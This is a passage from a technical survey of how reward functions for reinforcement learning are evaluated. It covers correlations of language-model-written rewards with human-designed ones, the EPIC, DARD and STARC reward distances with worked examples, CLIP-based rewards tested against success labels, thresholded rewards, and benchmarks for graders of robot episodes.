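All five generated rewards beat the baseline on rotations, and their correlations with it were between 0.30 and 0.47. Ma and colleagues treated weak correlation as a sign of novelty, but Field and colleagues treat it as a sign of constraint because the language model had less contextual information than the human designer. They see the effect in the low correlations and the shorter episodes. The baseline also uses 66 variables from the environment, while the generated rewards use between 5 and 12, so they could hardly follow it closely.

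The table does not support the idea that a lower correlation is better. Among the five generated rewards, the Spearman correlation between the second and third columns is −0.6, but five items in random order would give a value at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Field and colleagues also tested three of the policies on a real hand, after converting them to use only touch and joint positions. In that test, policies whose rewards correlated more with the baseline did better. DeepSeek's averaged 1.37 rotations, Gemini's 1.28 and GPT-4o's 1.18, against 0.99 for the baseline. Three policies are also too few to establish a relationship.

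Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They used a language model to write rewards for a racing game and compared them with the expert-designed reward behind GT Sophy, an agent that races at a superhuman level. They scored every generated reward on the same set of transitions. To collect these, they saved the policy at every tenth epoch of a single training run and had each saved policy drive a one-lap race from tenth place against 19 built-in opponents. The transitions therefore covered a range of driving skill and included plenty of contact with other cars. Using a shared set also avoided the problem of testing each reward on its own policy's transitions.

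They then compared each reward's correlation with the GT Sophy reward to the finishing place of a policy trained on it, and found a correlation of −0.177 between the two. First place counts as 0, so rewards closer to the expert design did slightly better, but the linear relationship accounts for only 3% of the variation in finishing place. These policies had trained for 300 epochs, a fifth of the full length, and probably had not converged, so the result concerns how well a policy performs after limited training on a reward.

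The same team also tested whether raising the correlation would raise performance. They took the final rewards from two unsuccessful searches and adjusted only the component weights, first to maximise the correlation with their best generated reward and then to match its scale, since correlation does not depend on scale. The adjusted rewards were almost perfectly correlated with the best one, but agents retrained on them could still perform worse than the agent trained on the best reward. In one case, the retrained agent finished in better places than before but collided with other cars more often.

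### What a value supports

A correlation means little unless it is reported with the reference reward and the transitions used to compute it. Someone else can check "r = 0.40 with the human-designed baseline, on transitions from the policy's own training run", but not "the reward has a fidelity of 0.40". The Eureka, Text2Touch and Gran Turismo correlations all use another dense reward as the reference, so none of them measures agreement with task success. In many of these experiments, the generated reward trained a better policy than the human-designed one, so a correlation of 1 would have meant reproducing the worse reward.

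If the Pearson correlation is exactly 1, the generated reward on the sampled transitions equals the reference reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Both rewards then favour the same policies, as long as those policies stay within the sampled transitions and all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, the constant changes how much the agent gains by ending it. A correlation of 0.9 shows only that the two rewards mostly moved together on that sample, and the remaining disagreement may fall on the few transitions that matter most, such as collisions.

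A correlation near zero means that the generated reward had little linear relationship with the reference on those transitions. The generated reward could still encode a better strategy, or it could be worthless, since random numbers would also score about zero. Potential-based shaping can also lower the correlation without changing the task.

A negative correlation means the generated reward tended to be high where the reference was low. If the reference is a human-designed reward, this is a reason to inspect the transitions responsible. It is much more serious if the reference is a correct success indicator. For instance, a reward that follows the reversed description of DoorCloseInward would correlate negatively with the success test.

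## Reward distances that ignore harmless differences: EPIC and its successors

Potential-based shaping can turn a high correlation between two rewards into a negative one without changing the task, so an evaluator who correlates raw values may reject a good reward. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes the shaping before correlating the rewards.

### Why shaping and rescaling are harmless

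Multiplying a reward by a positive number λ multiplies the return of every trajectory by λ, so the policy with the highest expected return stays the same.

Shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each transition. Over a whole trajectory, with later steps discounted, these additions sum to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) in the second, and so on along the trajectory, so after T steps only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and φ is bounded, γᵀφ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. That leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy does not choose that state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. If episodes end, γᵀφ(s_T) does not vanish, and the argument holds only if φ is zero in the final states.

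Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward may produce suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. The bonus for touching the cabinet handle, which made it optimal never to open the cabinet, is one such bug.

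### A three-state example

Suppose an agent moves between states A, B and C. Any move is allowed, including staying put, and γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for arriving in C and 0 otherwise. The shaped version uses φ(C) = −2 and φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Number of such pairs | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B to A or B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B to C | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| C to A or B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
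| C to C | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Over the nine pairs, equally weighted, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.37, yet both rewards have the same best policy. The shaped reward penalizes the agent for entering C and rewards it for leaving, but an agent that leaves incurs the penalty again if it returns. Starting from A, going to C and staying there earns a return of 10 under both rewards, alternating between C and A earns 5.26, and never entering C earns 0.

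### How EPIC removes the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form, a step called *canonicalisation*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, A is an action drawn from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws. So E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for a transition from s when the action and next state are drawn at random.

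To see the shaping cancel, write μ for the average of φ over the state distribution and list what shaping contributes to each term.

| Term | Contribution of the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γφ(s′) − φ(s) |
| + E[γR(s′, A, S′)] | γ²μ − γφ(s′) |
| − E[R(s, A, S′)] | φ(s) − γμ |
| − E[γR(S, A, S′)] | γμ − γ²μ |

The right-hand column sums to zero for any φ, provided that S and S′ have the same distribution and so the same μ.

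In the three-state example, the average shaped reward for leaving A or B is −0.27, for leaving C it is 1.73, and overall it is 0.40. The canonical value of the move from A to C is therefore

−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.73 − (−0.27) − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.67.

Under the original reward, the average for leaving any state is 0.33, and the same move has the value 1 + 0.30 − 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.67. Under both rewards, every move into C has the value 0.67 and every other move has the value −0.33.

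The EPIC distance between two rewards is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation of the canonicalised rewards over the coverage distribution. Like Pearson correlation, D ignores positive rescaling. Here ρ = 1 and D = 0, whereas the raw correlation would have given 0.83.

Opposite rewards are at distance 1 and unrelated ones are at 0.71, not 0.5, because the distance is not linear in the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and even 0.99 gives 0.07.

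EPIC is a *pseudometric*, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and can assign a distance of zero to rewards that are not identical. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. If a proxy that is easier to evaluate is within ε of the true reward, then a generated reward's distance to the true reward is at most its distance to the proxy plus ε.

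Many rewards depend only on the action and the resulting state. For these, each of the three averages is the same for every transition, so canonicalisation just subtracts a constant, which does not affect the EPIC distance. Rocamonde and colleagues use a version of this fact to compute EPIC distances for CLIP rewards from human labels. The same reasoning applies to Eureka's cabinet reward and its human-designed counterpart if the simulator computes both from the state after the action, as their terms suggest. If so, the published correlation of −0.30 corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.81 on the same transitions, and shaping cannot explain that distance.

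EPIC also does not remove nonlinear distortions. The rewards −d and exp(−20d), which had a correlation of 0.78 in the earlier example, are 0.33 apart. EPIC should separate them, because they can favour different policies.

### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small grid an evaluator can compute every average exactly. Elsewhere, Gleave and colleagues use two batches of samples:

1. Draw N transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
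2. Draw M pairs (x, u) of a state and an action, sampling the two independently. Gleave and colleagues took both from the states and actions in the coverage data.
3. For each transition and each reward, compute R(s, a, s′) + γ × (mean of R(s′, u, x)) − (mean of R(s, u, x)), where the means run over the M pairs. The last term of C is a constant, so it can be left out.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation of the two sets of results and convert it to a distance.
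5. Repeat with fresh samples and report a confidence interval.

The number of reward evaluations grows with N × M, so it exceeds a billion with 32,768 samples in each batch. Smaller batches are often enough. With 4,096 samples in each, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, and the widest 95% confidence interval was 0.023. They estimated that training policies with three random seeds for the same comparisons would have taken about four hours.

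### The regret bound and its assumptions

A distance would be of little use if it had no connection with what policies do. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret, the return under R_A lost by following π_B instead of π_A, is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ × D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. At every time step, neither policy may make a transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. If either policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply. This version of the theorem requires finitely many states and actions, but another covers continuous spaces for rewards that change smoothly.

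Regret approaches zero as D does, but the bound is very loose at ordinary distances. In the three-state example with uniform coverage, K is 9 because the optimal policy eventually repeats one of nine equally weighted transitions. If ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the original reward, 0.58, the bound is about 830 × D. Regret can't exceed 10 in this example, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.012, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9997.

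The bound applies to optimal policies, which training may not find. It is also one-sided, since a large distance does not imply large regret. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If the rewards do not depend on the action, all policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

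### What the original experiments found

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own:

- *Episode Return Correlation* (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total returns of whole episodes under the two rewards.
- *Nearest Point in Equivalence Class* (NPEC) searches all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the closest to the other, then divides by the other's distance from an all-zero reward. Outside small grids this requires gradient descent.

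One test compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of itself in PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. The correct distance is 0. EPIC gave less than 0.001, NPEC 0.58 and ERC 0.56. NPEC's error came from imperfect optimisation. ERC failed because shaping shifts each return by −φ(s₀), and the starting position varied between episodes. NPEC was also slow, taking 31 hours according to the EPIC paper's main text but about 8 according to an appendix.

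Comparing trained policies can miss a difference between two rewards. In a 3 × 3 grid, the rewards Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves as intended, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, their optimal policies differ, because the best policy for Cliff takes a penalty of 1 to stay away from a penalty of 4.

The more demanding test was whether distance predicts the return of trained policies. In PointMaze, an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards: one by regression on the true reward values, one from preferences between trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They added Mirage, the reward with a hidden flaw behind the wall. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the average true return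 of policies trained on it, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
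| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, depended much more on coverage. On random data, NPEC placed the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward, but on expert data only twice as far. The corresponding ratios were 22 and 1.5 for ERC, and 8 and 5 for EPIC.

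These results support EPIC as a way to tell good rewards from bad ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can rank rewards of similar quality. Two of the learned rewards were nearly perfect and two were useless, with none in between. Of the two good rewards, the preference reward had the larger distance but did better in the altered maze. Mirage was slightly closer to the true reward than the states-only AIRL reward under the mixture, yet policies trained on it did worse. Poor coverage can also reverse the ranking of good and bad rewards. When Gleave and colleagues confined the agent to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, above the worst AIRL reward's 0.558.

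Evaluators can also track the distance while a reward is being learned. In a small grid task from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), the distance between rewards learned from preferences and the true reward began to rise after 400,000 time steps, so further training made the learned reward worse by this measure.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

Canonicalisation pairs s with states drawn from anywhere, so it scores moves the agent could never make, such as crossing a room in one step. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a distance that covers every conceivable move remains valid if the environment changes, but such a distance can be misleading when the environment is fixed.

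Take a runner whose position at successive steps is 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. One reward pays for the distance gained, x′ − x, like the fitness function in Eureka's humanoid task. Another pays for speed, which it reads from a velocity variable in the resulting state. Suppose the two always agree in this simulator, so both pay 1, 2, 1 and 0. Writing μ for the average position, canonicalising the distance reward gives

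x′ − x + γ(μ − x′) − (μ − x) = (1 − γ)(x′ − μ),

which is proportional to the runner's position: 1, 3, 4 and 4. The speed reward does not depend on the starting state, so apart from a constant it stays at 1, 2, 1 and 0. The correlation is now −0.29 and the EPIC distance 0.80, for two rewards that never differ on a move the runner can make. If runners could teleport, the two rewards would define different tasks, and EPIC allows for that possibility.

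Rewards learned by a neural network have a further problem, because the network has seen no impossible transitions in training and its output there may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) as a remedy. It replaces the canonicalisation with

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

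where a model of the environment supplies the next states. S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s, and S″ one that it can reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the final distance formula is the same. Only the last term can still contain impossible moves, since S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but the two states are usually close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. As a sanity check, they included a reward called Feasibility, which gave a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use data from random actions.

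| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC put the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward did far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distance rose only from 0.050 for the regression reward to 0.064 for the preference reward, while return fell from 82 to 33. A single DARD value is therefore hard to interpret without values for other rewards. The Bouncing Balls result probably overstates EPIC's weakness, since Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks input features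 that behave badly on impossible transitions.

DARD needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment. A learned model mostly gave distances similar to the simulator's, but on expert data in Reacher it lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143. Wulfe and colleagues also advise against DARD where neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. Their example is robots with short time steps and a smooth reward such as negative distance to the goal. A large share of the tasks for which language models write rewards fit this description.

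### STARC and what its authors prove

If the environment is fixed, other changes besides shaping and rescaling are also harmless. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies which transformations preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The change in this example is called S′-redistribution, which can alter the rewards for individual next states as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. Rewards on impossible transitions can therefore take any value.

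Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built a family of distances that disregard all three kinds of change. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each member of the family canonicalises the two rewards, divides each by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. One canonicalisation they recommend is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the real environment and V(s) is the expected return, under R, of some fixed policy that starts in s. The policy can be one that acts at random. For the runner, the distance and speed rewards have identical values on every possible transition, so V is the same for both and their STARC distance is 0.

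The theorems concern worst-case regret. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the loss under R₁ from switching from π₁ to π₂, where π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns available under R₁. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies meeting the same condition, the switch loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

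Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors.

EPIC does bound regret, and Skalse and colleagues extend the original bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies. But the bound is proportional to the size of the reward, ‖R₁‖₂, which can be enormous even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. A policy may then lose nearly all of that gap even though the EPIC distance is small. In their terms, EPIC is therefore not sound in any environment. It is also not complete, because two rewards can order all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance.

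Gleave and colleagues had already argued that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. STARC avoids this limitation because it is defined for a given environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, any reward that does not depend on the action gives every policy the same expected return, and the STARC distance between two such rewards is zero.

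DARD has no proven regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that it is not complete, using an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle. The two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, but DARD still assigns a positive distance between them.

The STARC theorems also have limits. They prove that U and L exist but do not give values that an evaluator could use to convert a distance of, say, 0.2 into a maximum loss. The regret is also a worst case over all pairs of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as fairly strong.

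One experiment compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Random rewards in random environments have little in common with a robot task in which success is rare, so the order of the three distances may carry over to such a task better than the size of the gaps between them.

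In the continuous Reacher task, the STARC estimates were in the right order but far too high. The estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version was 0.90 instead of 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute differences. Estimates like these can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to confirm that any of them is correct.

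### Use on code rewards

No well-known study applies EPIC, DARD or STARC to rewards written by a language model, although a lesser-known one may exist. The Eureka, Text2Touch and Gran Turismo comparisons all used raw correlation. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. A simulator can usually supply ground-truth rewards to compare with a code reward, so a lack of them is rarely the obstacle.

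The closest work in robot manipulation is *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022), which uses EPIC to choose a skill. The robot had already learned many skills without being given a task, each with its own learned reward. The researchers searched for the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from a known task reward, computing EPIC's averages over 1,024 states sampled uniformly within the robot's workspace. On a pushing task, the chosen skill scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 75.4 for a similar search that tried skills in the simulator and 51.5 for a random choice. The distance is evidently practical to compute for simulated robots when both rewards accept any pair of states.

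Rewards written as code are often not functions of (s, a, s′), because a program may use the previous action, a counter of past successes or a progress value stored at the last step. They become such functions only if the state includes these quantities. The same applies to a reference reward that stays at 1 after the first success. Programs that do compare two states can also return extreme values on pairs of states that no real step could connect. For example, exp(10 × (x′ − x)) is 1.1 for a real step of 0.01 but about 22,000 for a jump of 1, so a few impossible jumps would dominate EPIC's averages.

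Programs that use only the action and the resulting state avoid this problem, but for them EPIC is just a rescaled correlation, so it has the same difficulty with rare successes. When successes make up 10% of the sample, the dense reward that ranked every success above every failure would be at an EPIC distance of 0.49 from the success indicator. When they make up 1%, the distance would be 0.64, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward.

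All three distances can also mislead when episodes end early, because they ignore a constant added to the reward at every step. In a task that stops when the robot falls, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step could make falling at once the best policy, yet the distance between the original and changed rewards would be 0. To avoid this error, an evaluator can model the end of an episode as a state with zero reward that the agent never leaves, and sample transitions both into and within that state.

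STARC takes the most work to compute. The evaluator must estimate V separately for each candidate reward, usually by training a network on the returns of the fixed policy, and exponential terms make those returns hard to fit. This still takes less compute than training a policy, but a search like Eureka's trains a policy on every candidate anyway. Using the distances to screen candidates before training would save more time. The reference would then have to be the success indicator, because screening by distance from a human-designed reward would have discarded many of the rewards that outperformed the human-designed one.

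## Testing embedding-based rewards against success labels

A CLIP reward depends only on the image of the state the agent has reached, so its EPIC distance can be computed directly from the Pearson correlation. An evaluator can then test the reward on a set of images that a person has labeled as successes or failures. This works even for tasks that have no coded success test, such as kneeling.

### From labelled pictures to a distance

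Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the task sentence and the picture as the reward. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot as follows:

1. Write down the condition for success. For kneeling, both knees must touch the floor and the robot must not be losing its balance.
2. Collect pictures. Rocamonde and colleagues took the training run that earned the highest reward from their largest CLIP model, ran every policy saved during it, and pooled the pictures from all time steps.
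3. Label each picture 1 if it shows the goal and 0 if it does not.
4. Compute the reward for each picture and its Pearson correlation ρ with the labels.
5. Convert the correlation to an EPIC distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Their Lemma 1 expresses the correlation through group averages. Let p be the share of goal states, m₁ and m₀ the mean rewards on goal and non-goal states, and σ the standard deviation of the reward over all states. The covariance of reward and label is

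p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The label has variance p(1 − p), so dividing by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ.

The proof derives this formula, but the printed lemma has integrals over the two groups instead of averages. An integral gets smaller as its group does, so code that implements the printed version will give wrong answers. With 1% goal states in the example below, it returns −1.18, which is impossible for a correlation.

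### How the share of successes changes the result

Suppose a CLIP reward averages 0.30 on goal states and 0.25 on other states, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. If p is the fraction of states that are goal states, the variance over all states is 0.02² + p(1 − p) × 0.05².

| Share of goal states | σ | Correlation | EPIC distance | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
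| 50% | 0.032 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Every row uses the same reward, and only the mixture of pictures differs. Changing the mixture moves the distance most of the way to 0.71, the distance for an unrelated reward.

The last column is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen goal state scores higher than a randomly chosen non-goal state. The ROC curve plots the share of goal states above each score threshold against the share of non-goal states above it. If both groups follow normal distributions, the area is Φ(0.05 / (0.02√2)) = 0.96, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The area does not depend on the proportions of the two groups, because it compares one state from each.

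EPIC distances from two labelled datasets are therefore comparable only if the datasets have similar shares of successes. If an evaluator reports m₁, m₀ and the spread within each group, readers can recompute the correlation for any other share of successes.

If a CLIP reward scores one failure too highly among thousands of images, this correlation barely changes, but a policy may learn to produce that failure. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the quality of the best policy for a CLIP reward depends entirely on the correlation.

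### Early results with CLIP

Many features of a picture have nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove them with *goal-baseline regularisation*, which needs an additional sentence describing the scene in its neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²,

where s and g now stand for the embeddings of the picture and the goal sentence, scaled to length 1. The term proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through g and the embedding b of the neutral sentence. With α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, and with α = 1 only the position along the line counts.

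In a toy example, let the two sentences have embeddings b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the third coordinate represents the colour of the floor, which neither sentence mentions. A kneeling robot on a bright floor has the embedding (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and a standing robot on a plain floor has (1, 0, 0). Under cosine similarity, the standing robot scores 0.80 and the kneeling robot 0.60. With α = 1, the floor's colour no longer affects the score, and the kneeling robot scores 0.99 and the standing robot 0.80.

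The projection also discards anything relevant that does not lie along the line, so α needs tuning. In the experiments, most intermediate values of α did better than 0 or 1. Regularisation lowered the EPIC distance to the kneeling labels for all four CLIP model sizes, and by more for the small ones.

Rocamonde and colleagues also plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must reach a flag at the top of a hill. In the plain version, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped before that point. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, the regularised reward roughly followed the shape of the hill. Agents trained on the textured version solved the task for most values of α, while no agent solved the plain version.

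Success labels would be a poor way to find this flaw, because every position below the summit is labeled 0 whether or not the reward rises steadily. A steady slope even increases the EPIC distance, because it spreads out the rewards within the non-goal group. If the simulator has a variable that measures progress, plotting the reward against it is easy and more informative.

The trained policies reached a 100% success rate on five of the eight humanoid tasks: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. A single researcher watched 100 trajectories per task and recorded whether the robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of 100 steps. The main text counts 50 steps as a success, but an appendix counts only values above 50, so it is unclear how trajectories rated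 50 were treated. Without a second rater, nobody can tell how much the labels depend on one person's judgement, and Rocamonde and colleagues concede that the protocol is basic and might be biased.

They suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot may fail to stand on one leg for a different reason, since its simulated feet are round and it might be unable to balance. An evaluator could test which explanation is right, without any training, by posing the robot on one leg and scoring the image with CLIP.

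Rocamonde and colleagues also compared four CLIP models on kneeling. The EPIC distance to the labels fell at a nearly constant rate with the logarithm of model size. However, policies trained with the three smaller models never knelt, while those trained with the largest model always did. The distance was lowest for the largest model, but its steady decline did not show how large a model had to be for training to work.

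All four models were tested on pictures from policies trained on the largest model's reward. If this biased the comparison, it probably favoured the smaller models, because the pictures leave out states that policies trained on those models' rewards would have reached. Still, the comparison covers only one task, with two training runs per model.

### Thresholded rewards

A similarity of 0.30 has no fixed meaning, so some methods convert it into a yes or no. The probability that Baumli and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare with a threshold β is

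P(l) = exp(sim(l)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(l′)/τ),

where l is the stated goal, sim is the similarity between the picture and a goal sentence, the sum runs over all goals l′ in a chosen set, and τ is a constant called the temperature.

The result depends on which other goals are in the set. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.30 to "lift the cup", 0.25 to "lift the plate" and 0.24 to "find the lamp". With τ = 0.01, P is 0.99 for the cup. Adding "lift the mug", with a similarity of 0.295, lowers it to 0.62. Subtracting 0.10 from all the similarities leaves P unchanged, so a picture that matches none of the sentences well can still pass the threshold. The result also depends on the temperature. With the original three goals, raising τ to 0.1 lowers P for the cup to 0.46. A test against success labels should therefore use the same set of goals, temperature and threshold as the training run.

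A thresholded reward can be described by its *precision*, the share of rewarded states that are successes, and its *recall*, the share of successes that receive the reward. The next table applies a threshold directly to the similarity in the earlier example, assuming normal distributions. The last column gives the chance of at least one false reward in a run of 100 unsuccessful steps, assuming errors are independent across steps.

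| Threshold | Recall | Failures rewarded | Precision, 50% goals | Precision, 1% goals | False reward within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 84% | 6.7% | 93% | 11% | 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.62% | 99% | 45% | 46% |
| 0.32 | 16% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 87% | 2.3% |

A threshold of 0.28 looks excellent on a balanced set of images, but early in training, when successes are rare, about nine in ten of the rewards it produces would go to failures. The area under the ROC curve is 0.96 in both cases. In practice, errors come in clusters because neighbouring video frames look alike, so the last column overstates how many episodes would contain an error.

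False positives do more harm than missed successes in this design. Baumli and colleagues end the episode as soon as the reward is 1, so a false positive gives the agent the full reward and removes its chance to do the task. After a missed success, the agent can stay where it is and may receive the reward a few frames later. This is a reason to set the threshold high, but not so high that the agent hardly ever finds the reward.

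Baumli and colleagues measured precision and recall on a fixed set of trajectories from Playhouse, a simulated home in which an agent finds, lifts and places objects. They varied β to trace the precision-recall curve. The curve improved as the vision-language model grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and agents trained with the more accurate models also earned higher true returns. The precision figures hold only for that dataset's mix of successes and failures.

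Thresholds remain common with newer models. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), which concerns robots that retry after a mistake, separates successful from failed episodes with a fixed cut-off of 0.9. *ProcVLM* (2026) also applies a fixed cut-off to predicted progress and scores the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables, so it depends on the share of successes in the same way. For the 0.28 threshold above, the coefficient is 0.78 when 50% of states are goal states and 0.29 when 1% are.

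### Grading whole episodes

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes similarity scores such as CLIP's as the early approach. Many recent reward models are larger vision-language models trained on successful and failed robot episodes. They take a video as input and return a grade, a percentage or a verdict.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no label with a grade from 1 to 5 for the state at the end of the episode. Grade 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 4 means a single minor requirement is missing, and 5 means every requirement is met. They measure the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and true grades. Most public robot videos show successes, so they created failures from them in two ways. One keeps the video and changes the instruction,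 so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure to "clean the pot". The other cuts the video short. They also added 1,000 test episodes from RoboArena, where failures had occurred naturally, and a person checked the grades of all 2,831 test episodes.

| Model | Error, all data | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
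| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base of RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, last of 22 models | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five grades were equally common. Fine-tuning improved the 8B model by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The training set and most of the test set contain failures generated by the same two methods, so part of the overall gain may come from training on similar artificial failures.

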